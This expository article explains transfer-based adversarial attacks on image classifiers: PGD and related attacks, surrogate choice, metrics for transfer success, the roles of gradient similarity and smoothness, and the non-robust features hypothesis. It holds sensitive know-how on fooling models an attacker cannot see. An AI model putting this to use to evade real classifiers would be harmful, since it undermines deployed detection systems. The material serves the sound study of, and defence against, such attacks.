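# Which source models produce adversarial examples that transfer

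## How transfer attacks work and how transfer is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "dog" or "school bus" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Researchers say that an adversarial example transfers when it also fools a classifier other than the one it was made to fool. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a fairly large fraction of adversarial examples fooled other networks, including ones that had a different number of layers, started from different weights, or learned from a separate set of images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added that the other models often give the same wrong label.

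Transfer matters for security because it lets attackers fool a model they cannot see by working on one they have. The attacker makes adversarial examples on the surrogate, a model whose weights they hold, and uses them to try to fool another model, the target, which they do not see while making the examples. How often the examples fool the target varies widely with the choice of surrogate, even when the attacker uses the same algorithm.

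### Attacking without queries

Some attackers who lack the target's weights can still send it images and read its answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that these query attacks need long runs of nearly identical images, which an operator can spot in the query history. An attacker can also use queries to train a surrogate that imitates the target. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow says that transfer improves as the imitation gets closer, whereas an attacker who trains a model on their own data "relies somewhat on luck". A transfer attacker in the strict sense never queries the target, so they have to rely mostly on the surrogate's properties.

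An attacker who never queries the target may still know something about it. In most experiments, the surrogate and the target share a public training dataset, ImageNet (labelled photographs in 1,000 classes), and differ only in architecture, the layout of the network's layers. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) counts this overlap in training data and labels as a breach of the black-box premise. The objection is fair, and laboratory transfer rates may well overstate what an attacker would achieve against a private system. However, adversarial examples can transfer even without known overlap. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) submitted 100 adversarial images made on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to the commercial service Clarifai.com, whose model and training data they did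 not know. They judged, subjectively, that the service returned irrelevant labels for 57% of the images.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for testing robustness. The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point close to it, and repeats one update:

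$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{k}$ the altered image after $k$ steps, $y$ the true label and $\theta$ the surrogate's weights. The loss $L$ increases as the model gives the true label less probability. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss would change as each colour value in the image increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same small step $\alpha$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker allows, and the projection $\Pi$ adjusts the image if a step takes the total change outside that set, so that the change is allowed again.

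Usually $\mathcal{S}$ limits the change to each pixel to at most $\epsilon$, the attack budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value shift by up to four levels and a budget of 16/255 by up to sixteen.

That attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, so they replace $y$ in the loss with that label and step downhill. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single uphill step of size $\epsilon$.

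Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly identical, which supports using PGD to test models. But the perturbations were far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. Many different perturbations therefore fool the surrogate about equally well, and because the PGD update doesn't use the target model, nothing in it favors those that also work on other models.

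In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The iterative version fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The usual explanation is that the iterative attack overfits to the surrogate. Some of the gap on VGG-16 may also arise because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, which the iterative attack need not do.

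The same inner attack also serves as a defence. In adversarial training, developers look for weights that keep the loss low on the worst allowed version of each training image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate this maximum. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images, with the loss averaged over all $n$ of them. The size of $\mathcal{S}$ is the training budget, which is fixed once the model is trained, whereas the attacker chooses the attack budget for each attack. A model trained only on unperturbed images is called standard. A model trained with this procedure is called adversarially trained,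 or robust, though robustness is a matter of degree. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest direct attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

### Which images count

The transfer success rate is the share of examples made on the surrogate that fool the target. For a target $F$ and $N$ adversarial images it is

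$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[F(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})\neq y_i\right] \quad\text{(untargeted)}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[F(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})= y_i^{\mathrm{tar}}\right] \quad\text{(targeted)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $y_i^{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the label the attacker chose. The formulas look harmless. The trouble is in deciding which $N$ images go in.

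The untargeted formula also counts mistakes the target already makes on clean images as successes for the attacker. Suppose a target classifies 80% of clean images correctly and an attack flips 5% of those. If the original mistakes remain, the measured success rate is 20% plus 4%, or 24%. A surrogate twice as good, which flips 10%, raises the measured rate to only 28%. For a fixed target and a fixed set of images, the surrogates still rank in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. Comparisons between targets with different clean accuracy become close to meaningless.

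Wang, Ge and colleagues, for example, count every misclassification over all 1,000 images as a success. Against VGG-16, the plain iterative attack scores 36.5% and a momentum-based variant (EMI-FGSM) scores 84.7%. Against an adversarially trained target, the same two attacks score 39.7% and 43.6%. Most attacks score a little above 40% against this target, regardless of how they score against others, probably because it already misclassified nearly that many images before the attack.

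The remedy is to drop those images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) computes its rate only over manipulated images that the target classified correctly before the attack. A stricter filter keeps only images that every model in the experiment gets right. Liu and colleagues used 100 such images for five networks, and Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 for four. Mahmood and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), compare models in pairs and keep the images that both get right. Images that pass the strict filter are probably the easy ones, and adding one weak model changes the sample for all the others. Partly for this reason, the benchmark *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports the target's remaining accuracy instead of a success rate.

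Some researchers also filter by the surrogate's results. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines the "fooling rate" as the share of examples that fool the target among those that fool the surrogate, and Inkawhich and colleagues use the same measure in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020). *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) combines the filters, counting only images that both models classify correctly when clean and the surrogate misclassifies when altered. The argument for combining them is that the rate otherwise mixes transfer with the two models' accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate.

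This last filter hardly matters for a standard surrogate, since PGD fools it nearly every time, but it matters a lot for a surrogate that resists attack. Suppose PGD fools the surrogate on half the images, and 40% of those also fool the target, while none of the rest do. The fooling rate is 40%, but an attacker who sends every adversarial image succeeds 20% of the time. The fooling rate is better for studying what models share, and the attacker's success rate is better for estimating risk. A surrogate can rank high on one and low on the other.

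### What the attack budget decides

Even when images misclassified before perturbation are excluded, an untargeted attack can transfer for two reasons. The perturbation may push the image in a direction to which both models are sensitive, or it may damage the image enough to lower the accuracy of all models, even if they have nothing in common.

A very large perturbation budget can inflate the measured transfer rate. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) reports a 100% transfer rate for PGD on InceptionV3 with $\epsilon$ set to 16, although the network's pixel values span a range of only 2.0. The average change was 1.99, so the resulting images were noise. With $\epsilon$ at 16/127.5, which is the usual 16/255 rescaled to that range, the attack still fooled InceptionV3 every time but fooled the two other classifiers only 18% and 17% of the time.

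A limit of 16/255 is the common convention, followed by both Zhao and colleagues and Wang, Ge and colleagues, but it may be too generous. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that it inflates transfer, and they propose 4/255 as the main test. They made examples on a standard ResNet-50, using 500 images that all the models classified correctly, and tried them on three newer standard networks: ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional, and ViT-B and Swin-B, which are vision transformers. They ran PGD and several attacks designed for transfer. The strongest transfer attack was OPS, which transforms the image before computing gradients. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

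| Attack | Goal | Attack budget | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Mean of the three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Any wrong label | 16/255 | 100.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| PGD | Any wrong label | 4/255 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| PGD | One chosen label | 16/255 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPS | Any wrong label | 16/255 | 99.8 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
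| OPS | Any wrong label | 4/255 | 96.4 | 21.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| OPS | One chosen label | 16/255 | 100.0 | 20.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 11.7 |

Both attacks still fool the surrogate at the small budget, so the drop is in transfer rather than in the attacks' basic strength. OPS loses four fifths of its transfer, and its lead over PGD shrinks from about 66 percentage points to about 12. Anyone who reads only the 16/255 rows will get a very different idea of how vulnerable these models are.

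These numbers do not fully support Wang, Zheng and colleagues' explanation that much of the success at 16/255 is damage. PGD had the same perturbation limit and fooled the three targets 6.2% of the time, so a perturbation of that size does not wreck an image by itself. A direction shared between models would also work better with a larger limit, because the image has to move some distance before its label changes. And OPS produced its chosen label 11.7% of the time at 16/255, which indiscriminate damage would almost never do with so many possible labels. Zhao and colleagues explain that a targeted attack needs a specific direction, while an untargeted attack can succeed along many, even random ones.

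Older results from Liu and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels out of 255, more than a 16/255 limit permits. Between pairs of networks, these perturbations fooled the target network 61% to 95% of the time when any wrong label counted, but produced the chosen label at most 4% of the time. One would expect this gap if much of the untargeted transfer came from damage to the image's useful content. Yet Gaussian noise added to the same images fooled the networks far less often than the attacks did. Noise is an imperfect control, since a structured perturbation could destroy useful content more efficiently, but the result makes it hard to attribute all untargeted transfer to image damage. It is sensible to treat a high untargeted rate at 16/255 as ambiguous and to trust it more when it holds up at 4/255 or with a chosen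 label.

Every figure in the table comes from one surrogate, a ResNet-50, but that name doesn't identify a single set of weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones, so two teams that both report using a ResNet-50 may have used different models. The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran plain PGD at 16/255 on an adversarially trained Swin-B, its average success against standard targets was 78.5%, higher than OPS had reached from the standard ResNet-50. With the attack held fixed, which properties of the surrogate change the transfer success rate?

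## Input smoothness and gradient similarity

PGD uses the surrogate's gradient to choose a perturbation, and the perturbation transfers if it also raises the target's loss enough. Gradient similarity measures how closely the two models' gradients agree on the original image. Input smoothness measures how little the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. Researchers use both to explain many of the differences between surrogates, but they don't always define "smooth" the same way.

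### Defining the two quantities

Let $L_s$ and $L_t$ be the losses of the surrogate and the target, and let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of these losses with respect to the same image $x$ with true label $y$. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_s,g_t)=\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2}$$

The cosine similarity between two networks' input gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its gradient has 3,072 components. Two random directions with that many components usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.1 between two networks therefore shows real agreement, even though the angle is still 84 degrees.

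For smoothness, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the image moves a little in any direction, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. They average this eigenvalue over images:

$$\sigma_s=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 L_s(x,y)\right)\right]$$

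A smaller $\sigma_s$ means a smoother model. In 2021, Yang and colleagues defined smoothness globally, using the largest change in gradient per unit of distance between any two possible images. Researchers can estimate the eigenvalue $\sigma_s$ from a sample of images, and it never exceeds this global constant.

A smooth model can have large gradients. In one dimension, the loss $50t$ has a slope of 50 and no curvature, while $0.01\sin(100t)$ has a slope of at most 1 and a curvature that reaches 100. An attacker could use the gradient at one point to predict how the first loss changes over any distance, but could predict the second only very close to that point.

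Gradient length and curvature often go together in trained networks, and some researchers measure one in place of the other. Chen, Dong and Xie (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*, study attacks on image generators and use gradient length as their measure of smoothness, because computing the Hessian of such large models would have taken too much compute. This substitution is reasonable, but it means that their conclusions about curvature are inferred from gradient length.

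A weakness of the raw eigenvalue is that it depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the surrogate's loss by ten multiplies its gradient and curvature by ten, but PGD produces exactly the same images because it uses only the sign of each gradient component. Curvature matters to the attacker only relative to gradient length. Two surrogates with different typical confidence can therefore differ in $\sigma_s$ for reasons that have little to do with transfer.

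Weight-space flatness differs from input smoothness in that it describes how the training loss responds to changes in the weights rather than in the images. Zhang and colleagues found that a training method that seeks flat regions in weight space, such as SAM, smooths the loss in the input only slightly and unreliably, and that penalizing the input gradient directly works much better.

### What a small step does to the target

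Suppose the attacker moves the image a short distance $r$ along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's loss is close to a straight slope over that distance, it rises by

$$\Delta L_t \approx r\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2}=r\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s,g_t)$$

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derived this expression. An attacker who had the target's weights would follow $g_t$ itself, so the cosine would be 1 and the rest of the expression would stay the same. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's effect that transfers, provided the attacker limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Under a per-pixel limit, the best step follows the signs of $g_s$, so the measure of alignment changes, but the idea is the same.

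Measured values are small. Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet18 surrogates with a VGG16 target, both trained on CIFAR-10. For a standard surrogate the average cosine was 0.141. For a surrogate trained with SAM and a penalty on its input gradients, it was 0.219. In angles, that is a move from about 82 degrees to about 77, which sounds like nothing. But the target and its gradient stay the same, so the step needed for a given increase in loss depends only on the cosine:

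$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}=\frac{0.141}{0.219}\approx 0.64$$

The better surrogate needs a step about 36% shorter to raise the target's loss by the same amount. With a step of the same length, it raises the loss about 55% more. These figures are rough because both cosines are averages over many images, while the formula applies to a single image.

The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, $\|g_t\|_2$, which no choice of surrogate can change. Demontis and colleagues call this the size of the input gradients and treat it as a measure of how vulnerable the target is. Gradient alignment, their second measure, is the cosine above. The third is the variability of the loss:

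$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[L_s(x,y)^2\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[L_s(x,y)\right]^2$$

The expectation is over surrogates trained on different samples $\mathcal{D}$ of the same kind of data. If the loss at a given point varies a lot between them, the peaks that an attack finds probably come from chance features of one training set, and the target won't share them. Variability is different from roughness, because a type of model could have a very uneven loss and still have $V = 0$ if the bumps were the same for every training set.

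Demontis and colleagues tested the three measures on a simple task, telling handwritten eights from nines. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used five types of surrogate, from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and trained a strongly and a weakly regularized version of each. Regularization discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. For every type, adversarial examples from the strongly regularized surrogate transferred better on average, and a statistical test over the ten repetitions supported the difference. The strongly regularized surrogates also had less variable losses. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did almost as well.

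Smaller perturbations were enough to fool the weakly regularized surrogates, which fits the idea that the attack was reaching a nearby local maximum of the loss that other models didn't have. The main findings also held for Android malware detection, where the attacker added up to 30 features to each malicious app.

Better-aligned surrogates produced perturbations that were more like those of a direct attack on the target and kept more of the direct attack's effect. The experiment doesn't show how much each measure contributes on its own, because stronger regularization lowered the variability and improved the alignment at the same time. The models were also very small by current standards (the neural networks for the digits had two hidden layers of 50 units). Estimating $V$ takes several training runs, ten in this case, which requires a lot of compute for a large image model.

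### Why smoothness matters more at large budgets

Real loss functions are curved, so a linear estimate of the loss becomes less accurate as the image moves farther. Moving the image a distance $r$ can change the surrogate's gradient by as much as $\sigma r$, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature along the way. If the gradient starts with length 1 and $\sigma = 1$, then at $r=0.25$ the gradient has changed by at most 0.25 and turned by at most about 14 degrees. At $r=1$ the change can be as large as the original gradient, so the gradient may have turned by almost 90 degrees or vanished.

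The same thing shows up in the loss. Moving along the unit vector $u=g_s/\|g_s\|_2$ gives

$$L_s(x+ru)\approx L_s(x)+r\,\|g_s\|_2+\tfrac{1}{2}r^2\,u^{\top}H_s\,u$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian. The slope term grows with $r$ and the curvature term with $r^2$. Raising the attack budget from 4/255 to 16/255 makes the largest possible $r$ four times longer, so the curvature term becomes four times as important relative to the slope. Gradient similarity, measured on the original image, describes the start of the path. A smooth surrogate lets the attacker keep using that direction for longer.

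The surrogate's curvature has no direct effect on a single-step attack such as FGSM, which uses only the first gradient. It does affect PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step and so follows changes in the surrogate's gradient that the target may not share. This may partly explain why FGSM transferred better than the iterative attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 in tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The target's own curvature also matters at large perturbation budgets, because even a perfectly smooth surrogate can move the image to a point where the target's loss no longer rises as its initial gradient predicted.

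### The lower bound on transfer

In 2021, Yang and colleagues used this reasoning to prove a lower bound on the probability that an example transfers. Zhang and colleagues revised the bound to use their local measure of smoothness. In both versions, an example counts as transferred only if both models classify the original image correctly and misclassify the altered one.

The proof goes through the two gradients. If a smooth surrogate misclassifies the altered image, curvature alone cannot have raised its loss enough, so the perturbation must have moved some minimum distance along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's gradient points in nearly the same direction, the perturbation must also have moved some distance along that one. And if the target is smooth, moving far enough along its gradient guarantees a wrong answer. Putting the steps together gives

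$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\ge\;(1-q)-(\gamma_s+\gamma_t)-\frac{r(1+q)-c_s(1-q)}{r-c_t}-\frac{r(1-q)}{r-c_t}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$$

with

$$c_s=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_s(x+\delta,y')-L_s(x,y)-\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma_s r^2}{\|g_s\|_2}$$

$$c_t=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_t(x+\delta,y')-L_t(x,y)+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma_t r^2}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

Chen and colleagues state the bound in the same form for image generators, with the global constant in place of the eigenvalues.

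- $r$ is the attack budget, here the largest Euclidean length of the perturbation $\delta$.
- $q$ is the largest share of examples that may fail on the surrogate itself. For PGD on a standard model it is close to zero.
- $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_t$ are the two models' error rates on clean images, which count directly against the bound.
- $S_{\min}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image. The square root is the distance between the two gradients once both have length 1, so it is 0 for identical directions and about 1.41 for perpendicular ones.
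- $c_s$ is the distance that a successful perturbation must have moved along the surrogate's gradient. The number $\bar\sigma_s$ is the largest curvature on any image, rather than the average. More curvature lowers $c_s$, because a bump can then do some of the work.
- $c_t$ is the distance along the target's gradient that is certain to fool the target. Curvature in the target raises it. The proof requires $c_t$ to be smaller than $r$.

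With everything else fixed, the bound rises when the gradients are more similar and when the surrogate is smoother. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to study both. But the true success rate can lie anywhere above this lower bound, so a surrogate with a worse bound may still transfer better. A change in training also rarely leaves everything else fixed.

There is a more basic problem, which appears when the terms are collected over one denominator:

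$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\ge\;\frac{(1-q)\left(c_s-c_t-r\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}\right)-2qr}{r-c_t}-(\gamma_s+\gamma_t)$$

This bound can be positive only if $c_s-c_t$ is larger than $r\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$. A perturbation of length $r$ cannot move farther than $r$ in any direction, so $c_s$ is at most $r$. The value of $c_t$ is at least zero if, on at least one image, the target's confidence in the true label before the attack exceeds its confidence in any wrong label afterwards, which is nearly always the case. A positive bound then requires the square root to be below 1, so the cosine similarity must be above 0.5 on every image. The averages measured between ResNet18 and VGG16 were 0.141 and 0.219. For models like these, the bound is negative and therefore trivially true, because a probability is never negative.

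The bound is zero or less even when the surrogate is identical to the target. The two gradients are then identical, but $c_s$ cannot exceed $c_t$, because $c_s$ is a minimum with curvature subtracted and $c_t$ is a maximum of the same quantity with curvature added.

The local definition of smoothness also leaves a gap in the proof, which needs a limit on the curvature at points between the original image and the altered one. Zhang and colleagues define $\bar\sigma_s$ only on original images. Yang and colleagues' global constant covers the points in between but is larger, which makes the bound even weaker. The theorem is best read as an account of how smoothness and similarity could combine to produce transfer, and whether they do so in real networks has to be measured.

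### How well the two quantities predict success

Zhang and colleagues made such measurements. They trained ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used standard training, adversarial training, four ways of altering the training images or labels, and several kinds of gradient regularization, including SAM. They attacked four targets per dataset with PGD at three attack budgets. For each of the 24 combinations of target and budget, they calculated how strongly the success rate correlated with smoothness and with gradient similarity across the surrogates. They also used a linear regression to calculate how much of the variance in success rate the two explained together. The table gives the range over the four targets. A positive correlation for smoothness means that smoother surrogates transferred better.

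| Dataset | Attack budget | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with smoothness | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.42 to 0.61 | 87% to 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 77% to 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.77 | 77% to 89% |
| ImageNette | 4/255 | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.41 to 0.50 | 69% to 85% |
| ImageNette | 8/255 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 70% to 84% |
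| ImageNette | 16/255 | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.63 | 75% to 83% |

Across all 24 combinations, gradient similarity correlates with transfer success at 0.59 to 0.92 and input smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77. Together they explain 69% to 92% of the variance. Similarity is the better single predictor in all but two cases, both on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Clean accuracy and success on the surrogate correlate only weakly with transfer, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept both at acceptable levels, which limits how much effect they could show.

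The table shows that on CIFAR-10, as the curvature argument predicts, the correlation with smoothness rises for every target as the budget grows, while the correlation with similarity falls. Against the ResNet50 target at 4/255, similarity alone explains about 83% of the variance, and adding smoothness brings that to 91%. At 16/255 the figures are 58% and 88%. The shift is much weaker on ImageNette, and almost absent there for DenseNet121. Part of the CIFAR-10 pattern may also be a ceiling effect, because at 16/255 even the standard surrogate's examples fooled DenseNet121 98.6% of the time, so better-aligned gradients could hardly raise the success rate.

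These correlations depend on which surrogates were compared. Several of the methods that alter images or labels produce surrogates with low similarity and very poor transfer. Such a group can produce a high correlation even if similarity is a poor guide to how the good surrogates rank. Each dataset also had only one surrogate architecture, so the correlations can't guide a choice between architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer. The 24 combinations reuse the same surrogates, so they are far from 24 independent tests. The regression describes the surrogates it was fitted to and was not used to predict the results of a new training method.

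Comparing surrogates with nearly equal gradient similarity gives better evidence about cause. A surrogate trained with a penalty on its input gradient had an average cosine of 0.139 with the standard VGG16 target, against 0.141 for the standard surrogate. Yet at a perturbation budget of 8/255, its adversarial examples fooled the target on 93.2% of images, compared with 71.4% for the standard surrogate. At 4/255, the rates were 55.6% and 42.3%. Smoothness is the obvious explanation, since input penalties make models much smoother and the gap is wider at the larger budget, as expected if smoothness is the cause. The penalty could still have changed something else that nobody measured. More smoothness also doesn't always help, since adversarial training with a large training budget makes models even smoother but worse as surrogates.

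Gradient similarity can also fail to predict which targets are easier to fool. The correlations don't show this because each one holds the target fixed. Zhang and colleagues also measured the standard ResNet18 surrogate against VGG16 targets with different training. The average cosine between gradients was 0.014 for a target trained on softened labels, no more than one would expect from random directions, and 0.131 for an adversarially trained target. Yet the untargeted attack succeeded on 72% of images against the target with softened labels and on at most 51% against adversarially trained ones. Differences in the targets' own vulnerability probably account for much of this, as Demontis and colleagues' first measure would suggest. But the 72% success rate, despite almost perpendicular gradients at the start, also shows that the gradient on the original image can be a poor guide to the rest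 of the attack's path.

An attacker can measure smoothness before the attack because it depends only on the surrogate, but measuring similarity requires the target's gradient, which a transfer attacker by definition doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the surrogate with other models that the attacker can train, because angles obey the triangle inequality. However, the inequality guarantees very little when the angles are this wide. If a stand-in model's gradient is 82 degrees from the target's and 60 degrees from the surrogate's, the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients may be anywhere from 22 to 142 degrees.

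The suggestion worked better in experiments than the geometry implies. SAM did well when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and it also raised gradient similarity to VGG16 targets trained in six different ways. But no surrogate was the most similar to every target. For a target trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, a mixup surrogate had a gradient cosine similarity of 0.160, while the surrogate that combined SAM with an input penalty reached only 0.073. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained has to use a surrogate that is fairly similar to most models, and cannot check whether the target is one of them.

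## The non-robust features hypothesis

The input gradients of separately trained networks agree more than chance would allow, and measuring their similarity doesn't explain why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the cause is in the training images, which contain patterns too faint for people to see that help predict the label, and that networks learn these patterns because they raise accuracy. If so, an attack on the surrogate reverses the patterns, and the perturbation transfers to any target that also relies on them.

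### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

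It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the perturbations within the attack budget. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on clean images, but an attacker can make that correlation negative.

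Suppose that an image consists of only two numbers. The first, $x_1$, equals $y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and might describe the shape of an animal's ears. The second, $x_2$, equals $0.1y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and might describe a faint tint. The tint predicts the label better, since its sign alone is right about 98% of the time, against 84% for the ears. After rescaling, its usefulness is 0.89, against 0.71 for the ears. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2, the usefulness of the ears falls to 0.57. The usefulness of the tint falls to −0.89, because the attacker can give each class the average tint of the other.

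Standard training ignores this difference and gives weight to any feature that lowers the loss. A classifier trained on these images will therefore rely heavily on the tint, and one perturbation will fool every classifier that does the same. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the attack budget. If the attacker can change each number by only 0.05, the tint still has a usefulness of 0.45, so it is robust.

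The formal definition allows some odd cases. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), a reply that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, builds a non-robust feature by adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition is too loose and base their argument on experiments.

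### The argument from shared features to transfer

The explanation of transfer has three premises:

1. Image datasets contain useful, non-robust features.
2. Standard networks rely on these features, and attacks such as PGD work by reversing them.
3. Networks trained separately on similar data rely on the same ones.

If all three hold, a perturbation that reverses the surrogate's non-robust features will also reverse the target's. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues had already found that adversarial perturbations fill a space of about 25 dimensions around an image and that different models share a significant part of it. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared directions are non-robust features. But Tramèr and colleagues also found that two models' decision boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless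 ones, so some of the overlap may reflect a more general similarity between the models.

To test the first two premises, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look wrongly labelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new label, and ran a targeted attack on a standard ResNet-50 to make it predict that label. They then paired the altered image with the new label. The perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, so a value typically changed by about two levels out of 255. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

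In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, so the labels had almost no connection with the visible content. In the other, they gave each class the label of the next class. The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly, but a network that learned from it would fail the test. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine.

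| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10%. Chance is harder to define for Restricted ImageNet, where 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs.

The 43.7% is the most telling figure because the network reached it even though the visible objects in its training images were paired with the wrong labels. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against shifted labels, its accuracy was only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. They also made the shifted-label images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose predictions seldom change under such small perturbations. A network trained on those images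 scored 5.8% against correct labels and 65.5% against shifted ones, because it had no strong non-robust features to learn from and learned the visible objects instead.

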